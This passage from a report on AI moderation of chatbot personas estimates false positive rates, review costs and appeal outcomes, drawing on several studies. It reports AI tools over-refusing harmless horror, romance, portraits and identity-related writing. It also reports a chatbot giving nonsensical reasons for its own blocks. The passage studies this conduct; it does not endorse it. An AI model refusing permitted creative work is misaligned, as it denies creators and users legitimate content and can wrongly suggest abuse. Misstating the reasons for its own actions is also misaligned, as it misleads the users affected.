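At the same recall, half of the flags would be correct if the false positive rate fell to about 0.38%, or one wrong flag for every 263 acceptable personas. That is about one-sixteenth of GPT-5.4's rate.

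Selecting personas before the joint check, as in the design above, would improve precision. Suppose the rules select 5,000 personas, including 400 of the 500 harmful ones. At GPT-5.4's rates, the check would then produce about 302 correct flags and 288 wrong ones, for a precision of about 51%. But the platform would miss 40% of the harmful personas overall, up from 24%.

Even 51% precision is probably too optimistic. The 4,600 acceptable personas in this group would include many that resemble Mia, such as adult characters with youthful faces, and the model would make more mistakes on them than on a typical profile. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the 4,600, precision would be about 25%.

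Human review turns many wrong flags into delays instead of rejections. Without the first selection, reviewing GPT-5.4's roughly 6,600 flags at two minutes each would take about 220 hours, and reviewing Claude's would take about 1,100 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they cleared 95% of GPT-5.4's wrong flags and upheld 90% of the correct ones, they would reject about 340 harmful personas and 312 acceptable ones, so nearly half of the rejections would still be wrong.

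### Whose personas get blocked

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between creators. Suppose 10,000 of the 99,500 acceptable personas have youthful-looking avatars, and the joint check flags 40% of them but only 2.5% of the rest. The overall rate would still be about 6.3%. Creators who draw in certain anime styles and young-looking adults who use their own photographs would receive most of the wrong flags. For them, a flag also suggests that they have sexualised a child.

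Fan characters are especially difficult to judge. JanitorAI, for example, allows adult versions of underage fictional characters. Such a persona with an adult age in the text, a romantic role and a youthful anime-style face has nearly the same signs that led to Mia's flag, and the decision depends on how old the figure looks to a particular model or moderator.

Similarly, a check that only looks for identity would flag both parodies and impersonations, because a celebrity's name and face identify the person equally well in each. A parody label like Meta's doesn't settle which of the two a persona is.

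The effects on fiction are better documented, although not on character platforms. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) analyses 130 Reddit posts and their comments about moderation in six AI tools, including ChatGPT and Midjourney. Users reported that tools blocked horror and fantasy as violent, romance as sexual, and harmless pictures of children as abuse. One image tool apparently blocked the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait. Some users gave up on ideas because they feared a warning.

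The researchers searched for posts about moderation, so they can't say how often harmless requests fail. They also found that the tools blocked many malicious requests and that some users were grateful. A cautious prompt can make wrong blocks more common, as it did for Gemini 1.5 on VLSU.

Errors can also vary with who the text is about. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) compared five text moderation systems on acceptable writing about nine groups of people. Most systems wrongly flagged at least one group's texts two or three times as often as the average, or scored them higher by a similar factor. Jigsaw's Perspective was more even, and its highest ratio to the average was 1.58, for LGBT content.

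Wrong flags also affected groups that are not minorities. On a collection that included film and television plots, Claude, given a moderation prompt, wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of all acceptable texts. Proebsting and colleagues examined 50 of the texts Claude wrongly flagged in that collection and found violence in 32. The systems were also more likely to flag both LGBT and straight content as sexual than content that mentioned no identity group, and more likely to flag content about disability as self-harm.

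These were text-only tests of systems from 2024 or earlier, but the same mistakes could enter a joint check through its text labels. If a model labels a gay teenager's coming-out story as sexual, the age rule will flag the persona even though both the story and the avatar are acceptable. A platform should therefore measure its false positive rate separately for different groups, art styles and genres.

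Wrong blocks can affect other users too, because a public persona may have thousands of chats. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) studied 3,383 Reddit posts describing romantic or sexual use of AI companions in *Technically Love*. Between 2017 and 2025, the discussion shifted from positive experiences of these relationships to platform governance, technical problems and real-world consequences. Someone who chats with a persona every day may care more about its removal than its creator does.

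### What review and appeals can repair

A creator can fix a problem only if the platform explains it. According to *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, users often received a generic notice that they had broken the rules. When they asked a chatbot why it had blocked them, it sometimes gave a reason that made no sense, probably because it had no access to the real one.

With the information from the full check, the platform could send Mia's creator a better notice, explaining that the avatar appears to show someone under 18 and that this isn't allowed for a romantic character. But detailed notices also help people evade the check, as the Roblox users did when they refined their spelling. This matters less for Mia, because replacing the avatar with a picture of an adult removes the harm. Doormat's creator, however, might respond to a notice about the photograph by using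 a cartoon of the same boy.

Many tools offer users little help after a block. Only five of the 14 AI tools in the same study clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked content. One user waited five months to get an account back.

Appeals on larger platforms do correct many mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. People are more likely to contest decisions they consider unfair, so the 30% figure doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions.

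Users in the EU can also take disputes to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social media platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre examined nearly 600 removed posts and disagreed with the platform in 52% of those cases. But in about two-thirds of its decisions on removed content, the platform hadn't supplied the post, so the centre decided in the user's favour without reviewing it. Its decisions took 65 days on average and aren't binding.

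This would be of limited use to these creators. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't cover Character.AI or the other dedicated character platforms. It also excludes disputes about impersonation and child sexual abuse material, and a platform might well reject a parody under the first category or an adult who looks young under the second.

An appeal can also reintroduce the weakness of separate checks. If the reviewer receives only Mia's avatar, a harmless drawing of a girl in a raincoat, the obvious decision is to restore it. The reviewer needs the complete profile the first moderator saw, along with the rule and the reason for the flag. A young-looking adult might have to prove their age to win an appeal, which means giving identity documents to a chat platform.

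Creators have no reason to appeal when a harmful persona gets through, so appeals can't measure recall. A platform could have moderators examine a random sample of unflagged personas, but the sample would have to be large. At GPT-5.4's borrowed rates, 122 harmful personas would remain among about 93,400 unflagged ones, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about 13.
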